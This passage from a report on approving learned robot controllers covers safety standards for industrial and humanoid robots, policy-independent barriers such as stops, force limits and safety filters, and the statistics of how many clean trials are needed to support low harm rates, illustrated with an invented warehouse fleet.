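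The old edition required a single performance level (a grade for how reliably a safety function works) for all safety-related control functions. The new part 2 lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each its own default level. For example, a protective stop has a higher default than an emergency stop. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment, which also means more paperwork.

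Part 2 now includes limits for contact between people and robots that work without fences. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces such as the arm. The standard also distinguishes between contact that clamps a hand against something and contact that pushes it away. An integrator could use these limits to set the force above which a contact counts as harmful in the invented warehouse.

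On 7 September 2026, the Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, which stops applying about four and a half months later. The listing does not automatically give a presumption of conformity under the new Regulation. That requires a separate listing, and it is unconfirmed whether ISO 10218 has received one.

Neither Umbreit nor ANSI mentions any requirement for testing a trained policy. The requirements they describe mostly concern the equipment around the policy, such as the stop, the speed limit and the force limit. An integrator can therefore treat the policy as an untrusted source of commands and ensure that no command can make the robot exceed those limits. This is probably the best available approach, but it is demanding because the limits must hold for every movement the policy might produce, including those no one saw in testing.

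The invented robot also has wheels, and a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks. An integrator who applied the two standards one after the other could miss a hazard that arises only from combining the arm and the mobile base, such as the base braking hard while the fully extended arm holds a full tote.

### Robots that fall over when the power goes

Cutting the power is a good way to stop a fixed arm if brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, so an emergency stop can make it fall on someone it would otherwise have bumped into.

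ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that need continuous control to stay upright, according to a February 2026 report in ZDNet Korea. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee therefore chose to group robots by whether they can fall when they lose power, so the standard will also cover four-legged and balancing wheeled robots.

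ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish the standard in about May 2028. Franklin calls this 36-month schedule fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. ISO has set up a separate working group on datasets for humanoids. Franklin expects the group to start the discussion of what data a safe and reliable AI-based humanoid needs. Its work is more directly relevant to learned control, but it is at an early stage.

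Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026), an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, reported that none of the five ISO texts the guide reviewed for humanoid and legged robots had been published. One of them, a new edition of ISO 13482 for service robots, was at the final approval stage. The summary is weak evidence, but it fits Franklin's timetable.

A humanoid maker can lawfully sell its robot in Europe even though there is no humanoid standard. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation doesn't list humanoids as a category, so a maker whose safety functions use no machine learning can assess the robot directly against the legal requirements and declare conformity itself. It must justify each choice itself and has no such standard to cite if an authority disagrees.

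The maker can also certify parts of the robot. Its scanners and safety logic can have their own certificates, and ISO 10218 may cover the work of the arms. Akshay Chalana, commenting under The Robot Report's article, reads the new definition of an industrial robot as including arms on a mobile platform but not the hazards of moving around. That is one reader's interpretation, but a buyer offered a "certified humanoid" should ask whether the certificate covers falling, because a certificate for the arms doesn't show that the robot is safe when it falls. Until a standard covers falling, the simplest protection is to keep people out of reach. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit people at least that far from its feet when it topples, and farther if its arms are stretched out.

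### China's humanoid standards

China is planning standards for the whole humanoid industry. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*, relaying the broadcaster CGTN, describes the standard system released in 2026. A technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) organised the work, with more than 120 research institutions, companies and users. The system's six parts run from common terms and components to applications, safety and ethics. The part on computing covers training data and how developers train and deploy models, so it addresses learned control more directly than the published accounts of ISO 10218 do.

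Much of the detail in China's standards for humanoid robots is still missing. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on an August draft from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028. They would include methods for grading what a humanoid can do, a system of unique identifiers, and requirements for robots in industrial settings. The ministry took comments until 23 September, but it is unconfirmed whether it has since adopted a final version.

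Neither report describes an authority that must approve a humanoid before it starts work, or the evidence such an authority would want. Even so, in June MIIT and the regulator of state-owned assets launched an initiative that aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, and for the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand. A capability grade would help buyers compare these machines but would be a poor substitute for a safety assessment, because a robot that can do more can also hurt people in more ways.

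### Approval of automated driving

European carmakers need type approval for an automated driving system, which means a public authority must approve the vehicle type before anyone sells it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules it reviews include UN Regulation 157 for Level 3 systems (a driver must be ready to take over) and EU Regulation 2022/1426 for Level 4 systems (no driver is needed within the permitted conditions). It is unconfirmed whether the EU changed its regulation in 2026.

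Both texts require the manufacturer to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This gives developers a benchmark, but Nolte and colleagues point out that neither text defines risk. A manufacturer and an authority could accept this test and still disagree about whether a system passes if, for example, it injures fewer people but breaks more traffic laws.

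The UN went further on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (WAM, the Emirates' news agency, 2026) lists the main requirements. A driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the product's whole life. They must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After launch, they must monitor and report its performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

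Auditors of a safety management system examine how the company works, such as who investigates incidents and who can stop a release. The manufacturer also has to argue that the particular system is safe. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) describes this argument as "structured evidence", which is essentially a safety case. Requiring both is sensible because a well-run company can still build an unsafe system, and a company can mishandle the next update even if its current system tests well.

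The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement must accept vehicles approved by one another, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. China is writing its own mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 based on the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

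Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. WAM said in June that they would enter into force in about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind them, told AFP that he expected January 2027. Guichard is the better source, and if he is right, the rules are not yet in force as of December 2026.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, centres its evaluation on the safety case. It sets out what the safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it lets the people making the case set the acceptable level of risk. A robot company could borrow this structure more easily than the comparison with a human driver, because warehouses probably lack the records that comparison needs.

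### Conformity and safety

A robot can satisfy the law and the standards while its learned controller remains far too dangerous. Suppose the invented robots have a certified scanner and stop, which prevent harm 99 of every 100 times the arm heads for a person. The owner is choosing between a controller that sends the arm towards a person in 1 of every 1,000 exposed transfers and one that does so in 1 of every 10.

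| Invented controller | Movements towards a person a year | Harmful contacts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40,000 ÷ 1,000 = 40 | 0.4 |
| Careless | 40,000 ÷ 10 = 4,000 | 40 |

Both robots have the same scanner with the same certificate. The certificate is evidence of how well the stop works when triggered, but the controllers differ in how often they trigger it.

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to estimate the probability of injury, but it sets no maximum rate of harmful contacts and no minimum number of trials. If the manufacturer may declare conformity itself, no outsider has to check the estimate before the robot starts work. The Regulation also allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting every safety objective. The machine must then come as close as possible, which for a new technology may not be very close.

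It makes sense not to write a single number into the law, because the Regulation covers chainsaws and vehicle lifts as well as robots, and one limit for all of them would be useless for most. Type approval for cars doesn't fully solve the problem either, since someone still has to turn "competently and carefully driven" into a rate. But type approval does at least require the manufacturer to persuade an authority before the car goes on sale.

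The robots will come with a declaration of conformity, but the warehouse owner needs separate evidence of how often this controller sends the arm towards someone in these aisles. The owner should require that evidence in the purchase contract, because the supplier will have much less reason to run the trials once it has been paid.

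## Safety functions that do not depend on the learned controller

At a release gate, the approver should first identify which hazards are contained by something other than the learned controller. If a locked fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, nobody has to prove that the policy avoids people, even after retraining. If only the policy keeps the arm away from them, that proof is needed again after every change to the weights. Independent safeguards matter because, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), engineers generally cannot show that a learned policy will never propose an unsafe movement. The paper recommends putting an enforcement layer between the policy's output and the motors.

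Engineers can build that layer from several safety functions.

| Function | What it does | In the invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Halts dangerous movement when a safety device triggers it | A scanner detects a leg and the robot brakes |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops the robot as a person gets closer | The robot slows at four metres and stops at two |
| Power and force limiting | Caps how hard the robot can push or strike | The motors cannot exceed a set force |
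| Workspace limit | Keeps the robot out of an area | A steel block stops the arm from swinging over the walkway |
| Interlock | Allows one action only while a condition holds | The robot cannot move while the charging-bay gate is open |
| Runtime assurance | Hands control to a simpler, verified controller | That controller brakes the base and holds the arm still |

An emergency stop is weaker protection than a protective stop because someone must notice the danger and reach the button in time.

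### The distance a robot needs to stop

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a calculation. The robot has to start stopping early enough to be at rest before a person walking towards it arrives. In simplified form, the required separation is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + M

Here v_h is the person's approach speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the braking time. B is the braking distance. M is a margin for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for a hand that reaches past the point where the sensor detects it.

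Yang and colleagues work through an example that would suit the hypothetical robots. In it, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot drives at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the robot then brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops in 0.5 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 |
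| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Braking distance | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 |
| Margins | | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

A packing station with only 1.5 metres of clear space fails this test. The owner could move the station, put up a barrier, fit better brakes or slow the robot down. At 0.7 metres a second, the required distance falls to about 1.47 metres, which just fits.

These inputs are illustrative, and a real site has to use measured ones. If a full tote halves the robot's braking power, the required distance rises from 1.90 to 2.95 metres, and an integrator who ran the stopping tests with empty totes would put the boundary more than a metre too close.

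Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required separation, because the person and the robot both keep moving. Waiting for a policy that makes three decisions a second could add 87 centimetres. This is a good reason to connect the scanner to the brakes without going through the policy.

### The force of a contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. For a brief collision in which the person can move away, Yang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the peak force:

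F = v × √(k × μ)

The closing speed is v, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot, where m_person is the mass of the body part and m_robot is the mass of the moving part of the robot.

Suppose the arm has a moving mass of 12 kilograms, the body part has a mass of 4 kilograms, and the effective stiffness is 30,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ is then 3 kilograms, and the contact force is 300 newtons for each metre per second of speed. If the force limit is 150 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.5 metres per second. Padding that halves the effective stiffness would raise the maximum speed to about 0.7 metres per second.

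The contact area matters too. A force of 150 newtons spread over ten square centimetres of padded arm gives a pressure of 15 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on the corner of a tote, with a contact area of a quarter of a square centimetre, gives 40 times that pressure. Yang and colleagues treat the formula as a preliminary check, to be followed by contact tests on the robot. The formula also doesn't apply to a hand trapped against a shelf.

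### A simpler controller that takes over

Runtime assurance pairs the policy with a controller simple enough for engineers to verify. In the Simplex arrangement, the policy controls the robot as long as the simple controller could still bring it to safety. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state where that is no longer possible. The simple controller only has to stop the robot safely, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a model with billions of weights. They also have to verify the monitor, because even a perfect simple controller can't bring the robot to safety if it takes over too late.

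At every control step, a safety filter replaces the policy's command with the closest command that satisfies a safety rule. The rule limits how fast a quantity h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, may shrink, and the limit tightens as the boundary gets closer. For example, suppose h is the arm's distance in metres from a marked walkway, and the arm may approach at no more than 2 × h metres a second. The limit is then 60 centimetres a second at a distance of 30 centimetres, 10 centimetres a second at 5 centimetres, and zero at the edge. If the policy commands an approach at one metre a second from 30 centimetres away, the filter reduces the approach speed to 60 centimetres a second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

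*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports tests of a safety filter on π0.5, a VLA model. The filter cut the share of trials with a collision from 46.0% to 22.4%, while task success fell only from 67.6% to 64.6%. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

That is a large improvement, but the filter still allowed collisions in more than one trial in five, which is too many for use near people. Better perception would have helped only a little. When the experimenters gave the filter the exact shapes and true motion of the hazards, collisions still occurred in 18.4% of trials. The filter's design, or the arm's limited ability to get out of the way, probably accounts for most of the remaining collisions.

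### What a performance level means

An approver who relies on a stop needs to know how often it will fail. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. For PL d, the range is one in ten million to one in a million.

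According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 sets PL d as the default for a protective stop and for a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 millimetres a second or less. The default for an emergency stop is PL c. The 20 robots in the invented fleet run for a combined 40,000 hours a year, so a PL d stop would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet once every 25 to 250 years on average.

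Nobody could establish such a figure by watching a few robots. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe how engineers build it up from the parts:

- The *category* describes the structure, including whether a second channel still works when one fails.
- The *mean time to dangerous failure* comes from component data. For a switch that cuts motor power, it depends on how many cycles the switch survives.
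- *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself.
- A check for *common-cause failure* asks whether a single event, such as overheating, could disable both channels.

Ding and colleagues, who work for the safety-controller manufacturer Siemens, use one of its emergency stops as an example. The detection part contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety computer 5.0, and the pair of switches that cut the power about 1.5. The total of roughly 7.4 qualifies for PL e. These figures apply only to those components, so an integrator who uses other parts has to repeat the calculation.

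The method doesn't work for a learned policy, because the policy's weights don't wear out and no manufacturer can look up how many unfamiliar scenes the policy will handle before it fails.

Even for a stop, a performance level describes only failures of the equipment, which is less than buyers may assume. A scanner that works perfectly but sits too high to detect a crouching person has not failed in this sense. Neither has a stop that triggers on time but cannot prevent contact because someone stepped out half a metre from the arm. A PL d stop could therefore prevent harm only 99 times in 100, with blind spots and late appearances causing nearly all the misses.

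### Enforcement coverage

Yang and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much of the safety argument still depends on the policy:

enforcement coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards

A hazard is critical if it was judged intolerable in the risk assessment. A barrier is policy-independent if it works without relying on the learned controller. Rated stops, mechanical limits and separately evaluated safety filters can meet this definition.

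The measure helps engineers plan what to recheck after a change. New weights may invalidate the evidence about a hazard that has no such barrier, but where there is one, engineers mainly need to recheck the evidence when the barrier, its sensors, its timing or the ODD changes.

But coverage is a poor measure of risk because it counts barriers but leaves out how well they work and how bad the harm would be. The following warehouse figures are made up.

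| Critical hazard | Independent barrier | Dangerous movements a year | Share the barrier stops | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm swings at a standing person | Scanner and stop | 40 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Arm swings at a crouching person | The same scanner, which often misses them | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Base drives at a person | Scanner and stop | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Gripper closes on a hand | Force limit | 50 | 98% | 1 |
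| Tote falls on a foot | None | 2 | 0% | 2 |

Four of the five hazards have a barrier, so coverage is 80%. An approver who looked only at coverage would work on the falling tote, the one hazard without a barrier, although more than half of the 9.4 expected injuries are to crouching people, whom the table lists as protected. Coverage would also stay at 80% if the unprotected hazard could crush a skull instead of bruising a foot.

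A supplier can raise coverage without changing the robot. If the supplier splits "base drives at a person" into six hazards, one for each of six aisles, nine of ten hazards have a barrier and coverage rises to 90%. Yang and colleagues say that coverage does not measure residual risk or readiness for certification, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing, timing and integrity. The list of hazards without a barrier is therefore more useful to an approver than the percentage.

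### Why the policy still matters

Behind a locked fence, the policy's behaviour is nearly irrelevant to people's safety. The arm can swing wildly without touching anyone, and the main damage is broken totes.

When people and robots share the floor, safety still depends on the controller, as the earlier comparison of a careful and a careless controller behind the same stop showed. For the careless controller to be as safe as the careful one, its stop could miss only 1 dangerous movement in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. Force limits come closer to making the controller irrelevant to safety because they cap the severity of a contact, however often contacts happen. But a robot weak enough to be harmless may be too weak to lift a full tote.

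A robot can cause harm without touching anyone. If it tips over a tote of cleaning fluid in an empty aisle, the scanner does not trigger because nobody is there, but someone can slip on the puddle an hour later. A load can also fall on someone outside the monitored area. These hazards need their own barriers, such as sealed containers and a gripper that stays closed when it loses power. Stopping can also cause the robot to drop its load, which is one reason the new ISO 10218 requires a "normal stop" for ordinary use, such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that this stop has to work safely, for example without releasing the load.

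Barriers can also share a weakness with the policy. If the same camera guides the arm and detects people, one dirty lens can make the policy reach for the wrong place and disable the protection at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that even redundant parts may share software, calibration, communication or power.

Suppose each of two sensors fails to detect a person once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million times. Ding and colleagues cautiously assume that 10% of failures have a common cause. At that rate, both sensors miss the person about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. An approver should therefore check whether the barriers share a lens, power supply or clock before accepting that they are independent.

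### Robots that need power to stay upright

A walking humanoid falls when it loses power, so cutting power is not the safe last resort that it is for most machines. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and point out that a falling humanoid can injure someone nearby who was not touching it.

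Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". They built a work cell for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, with a light curtain across the open side and a safety-rated computer that sends a wireless stop command. Engineers can assess this equipment with the usual methods. But once the command reaches the robot, the result depends on an ordinary onboard computer and the maker's own balancing controller, and neither has a failure rate that engineers could use in the calculation. Braking too hard can cause a fall, and a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stop.

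The estimated worst-case response time is about 1.1 seconds, but the listed maximum times add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless link takes the full 192 milliseconds that its watchdog timer allows. The slowest of the twelve trials in which communication was cut also took nearly 1.3 seconds, though the robot stayed upright in all of them. At a person's walking speed, the extra time adds about 27 centimetres to the required separation, not counting the robot's own movement.

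One response is to train a controller specifically for stopping, as *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) does for a simulated G1. The controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that began from unfamiliar body positions and speeds. Two further learned models estimate whether the robot can still stop upright. Unless both indicate that it can over five consecutive readings, the robot switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement as the robot goes down.

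In a separate test with 16,161 more familiar starting states, the robot would have fallen 797 times if it had always tried to stop upright. The check wrongly approved only 31 of those attempts, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. With the check, the robot would go down with damped joints or fall about 2,290 times, nearly three times as often as it would fall without it. The check is an improvement only if going down with damped joints is much less dangerous to bystanders than a failed stop, which the experiment did not test.

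Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a physical robot. In the hardest of the five movements, 28 of 30 stops failed. The researchers had not recorded the robot's position, so they inferred the falls from the outputs of the models they were testing, which makes the results weak evidence about those models. More importantly, a learned stop is still a learned controller. It is independent of the policy that moves the totes, but it has no performance level, so an approver can't treat it like a brake.

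The task policy also affects whether a stop can work. In Long and colleagues' simulations, stopping became much harder at speeds between two and three metres a second. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes keeping the robot within the set of states from which its fallback controller can reliably stop it. For a first deployment, a strict limit on walking speed would be cruder but easier to check.

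Some manufacturers are looking for alternatives to a sudden stop. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported that Agility Robotics announced its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the 129-kilogram robot can move around people, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses when someone comes too close. These are the company's claims for a product that it doesn't expect to offer generally until late 2027. Sitting down seems sensible because a lower robot has less far to fall, but a buyer would need to know how long it takes with a full load and how often the robot loses its balance on the way down. ISO still lists its standard for balancing robots as a committee draft.

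### Stops that people learn to bypass

Workers may disable a safety stop that triggers too often. The invented fleet makes 40,000 exposed transfers a year, or 160 per shift. If the scanner stopped the robot at every transfer, and a worker needed two minutes to walk over, check the area and restart it, the restarts would take more than five hours of staff time per shift. Eventually somebody would tape over a scanner or learn which setting turns it off, and the stop would no longer protect anyone, even though its documented performance level would be unchanged.

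Gradual responses can avoid some stops. A robot that slows down when a person is four metres away may never have to stop, because most people walk past. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, describes the same aim of replacing an on-off response with responses that depend on how close the person is. The normal stop in ISO 10218 also lets staff pause the robot without pressing the emergency button.

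A less erratic policy would cause fewer stops, which is another reason its behaviour matters even behind a good barrier. Ding and colleagues left the rate of unnecessary stops in their humanoid cell to a later study. An approver should ask for that rate and the time each restart takes before the robots start work, and then check whether staff could disable the scanner unnoticed.

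## How much trials under normal conditions can prove

Testers have to run trials to find out how often a learned controller causes harmful contacts. They usually start under nominal conditions, meaning inside the ODD with every component working as specified.

In the invented warehouse, testers place a dummy fitted with force sensors within the robot's reach. With the scanner and stop working, the robot makes 3,000 exposed transfers past the dummy without harmful contact. This result is good but weaker evidence than it seems.

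### A clean run of trials

If the chance of a harmful contact in one exposed transfer is p, the chance of completing n transfers without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, there is practically no chance of completing 3,000 transfers without a harmful contact. If p is 1 in 4,000, which is enough to hurt ten people a year in this warehouse, the chance is about 47%.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

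upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Harmful contacts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 5,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 |

The last column shows the highest rate of harmful contacts that the trials can't rule out, not a forecast. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could be zero a year, but it could also be as high as 40.

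Research papers usually report far fewer trials than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. The median was 15 real-robot trials per task or condition among the 39 papers that gave this number. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 gave no number of trials. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), another survey, uses the formula above to show how little 20 or 50 clean trials establish. Such small tests can show that a new training method is promising, but they provide almost no evidence about rare injuries.

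The number of clean trials needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes ways to test a learned policy without looking inside it, calculates that about 45 clean trials support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number is 59. An approver who compares two suppliers' bounds should check that both used the same confidence level.

### When some trials fail

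The Clopper-Pearson bound applies the same reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ and gives the earlier formula. Otherwise, standard statistical software can solve it.

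| Harmful contacts | Observed rate in 3,000 trials | 95% upper bound in 3,000 trials | Trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 630 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 390 | 7,800 |

If the limit is 1 in 1,000, one harmful contact in 3,000 trials fails the test, even though the observed rate is a third of the limit. The last column applies only if the team chose the larger number before it started.

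Testing requires many more trials when the true rate is close to the limit, as *CORE-RL* also points out. A controller with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of passing a 4,700-trial test against a limit of 1 in 1,000. A controller with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, also within the limit, would need a test of about 19,400 trials to have even an 80% chance of passing. A developer with a small testing budget therefore needs a controller much safer than the limit.

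*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter version of the Clopper-Pearson bound to test policies learned from human demonstrations. This version adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which removes the slack caused by counting in whole numbers. The bound tightens most in tests with few trials. An approver could object that two laboratories with identical results would publish slightly different bounds, and that a team might redraw the random number until it got a favorable bound.

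The researchers tried the method on a robot arm that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, with 50 trials in each of two scenes that differed from its training. With no other red object in view, the arm succeeded 38 times, which supports a success rate of at least 64.1%. With another red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, which supports a rate of at least 3.5%. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the policy for the first scene but not for the second.

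### One in a million

The fleet in this warehouse makes 40,000 exposed transfers a year. An owner might want no more than one harmful contact per million exposed transfers, which would mean one every 25 years. Supporting that rate requires about 3 million exposed transfers without a harmful contact, which would take the fleet 75 years of ordinary work.

Testing is faster in a test hall because the dummy is always within reach. At 50 transfers an hour, one robot could finish 3,000 trials in 60 hours, but 3 million would take nearly seven years of nonstop operation. If one harmful contact occurred during those trials, the number of trials needed would rise to about 4.7 million.

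In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined software for systems such as aircraft controls. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours would require more than a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years with a single copy. They also rejected writing several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and nobody could run enough tests to show that they fail independently at such low rates.

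Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same argument about automated driving in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To support a claim that automated cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

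A robot may cause harmful contact only once in a million exposed transfers, but its developer can't show this by counting clean trials. If separate tests show that the robot's stop prevents harm 99 times in 100, the controller can move dangerously as often as once in 10,000 exposed transfers and the robot will still meet the target. About 30,000 trials without a dangerous movement would support that rate. Multiplying the two failure rates works only if the stop does not tend to fail in the situations where the controller is most dangerous. Simulated trials can add evidence to the extent that the simulator matches the robot.

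### Approval by posterior probability

A confidence bound shows how often a controller performing exactly at the bound would pass the trials by luck. It does not give the probability that the tested controller is better than the bound, so an approver cannot use it alone to determine how likely the controller is to meet the requirement, which is often what they want to know.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, calculate the probability directly. They start with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and update it with the trial results to get the *posterior*. Their prior is uniform, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is a standard curve called Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).

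If a controller must succeed at least 95% of the time and has had no failures in n trials, the probability that it meets the requirement is 1 − 0.95^(n+1). The observed success rate is 100% after either 10 successes in 10 trials or 200 in 200, but this probability is 43% in the first case and over 99.99% in the second.

Under the decision rule, the approver accepts the controller if the probability is at least 95%, rejects it if the probability is at most 5%, and otherwise runs more trials. Jiang and Yang allow no decision before 30 trials and stop at 100. The rule suits a release gate well because it specifies when to collect more evidence.

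They tested the rule on simulated landing controllers, which had to touch down slowly and level, on both legs and near a target. They trained the controllers with PPO and SAC, two widely used algorithms for learning by trial and error, and saved versions at different stages of training. These are six of the twelve versions.

| Version | Reported success rate | Probability that it meets 95% | Decision |
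|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 41.3% | Nearly 0 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 24% | Continue |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.05% | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 57% | Continue |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.2% | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 96% | Approve |

The rule rejected nine of the twelve versions, each after 30 to 32 trials. A simpler gate that approves any version with an observed success rate above 95% would have accepted the last PPO version, although the evidence supported only slightly better than even odds that it met the requirement.

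The experiment demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about real landings. It used a simplified two-dimensional simulator, and Jiang and Yang did not repeat the whole procedure many times to see how often it approves inadequate controllers. They also report that the successful SAC version was approved after 74 trials, which conflicts with the approval rule. With a uniform prior, approval can come after 58 trials without a failure or after 92 with one, but not at 74.

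The requirement would be far too weak to protect people. If the hypothetical robots made harmful contact in 5% of exposed transfers, they would strike 2,000 people too hard every year.

The answer also depends on the prior. Suppose a new version of a controller succeeds in 10 of 10 trials, and the team also counts an earlier version's 100 successes in 100 trials as if the new version had achieved them. The probability that the new version meets the 95% requirement rises from 43% to 99.7%. Counting the earlier trials may be reasonable if the two versions differ only by a corrected typing error, but not if the team retrained the model.

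The problem is worse for rare harm. With a uniform prior, 3,000 clean transfers give a 95% probability that the rate of harmful contact is below 1 in 1,000, which nearly matches the ordinary bound. They give only a 0.3% probability that it is below one in a million. An optimistic enough prior could raise the second figure to 95%, but then nearly all the confidence would come from the prior. An approver should ask for results under both a uniform prior and the team's preferred prior, and for the evidence behind any difference.

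### Stopping when the results look good

The ordinary bounds apply when the team fixes the number of trials in advance. Vincent and colleagues note that a team breaks this condition if, for example, it keeps running trials until enough succeed.

A controller whose true rate of harmful contact is exactly 1 in 1,000, the limit in the warehouse example, has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without any harmful contact. A team that sees one contact might use the table of bounds to extend the test to 4,700 trials, then to 6,300 after a second contact and 7,800 after a third. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the controller now has four chances to pass, and its overall chance of approval is about 11%. With no limit on the number of extensions, it would eventually pass.

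The team can stop early to reject a robot, because doing so can't lead to a false approval. If the dummy takes five hard blows in the first hundred trials, the team can send the robot back to the developer without running the rest.

Jiang and Yang's rule also has this problem because they check the probability after every trial. Under their settings, a controller just short of the 95% requirement would be approved about 8% of the time, not 5%. A Bayesian may reply that the posterior is still correct if the prior is right, but that is less reassuring to an approver who wants to limit how often bad controllers are approved.

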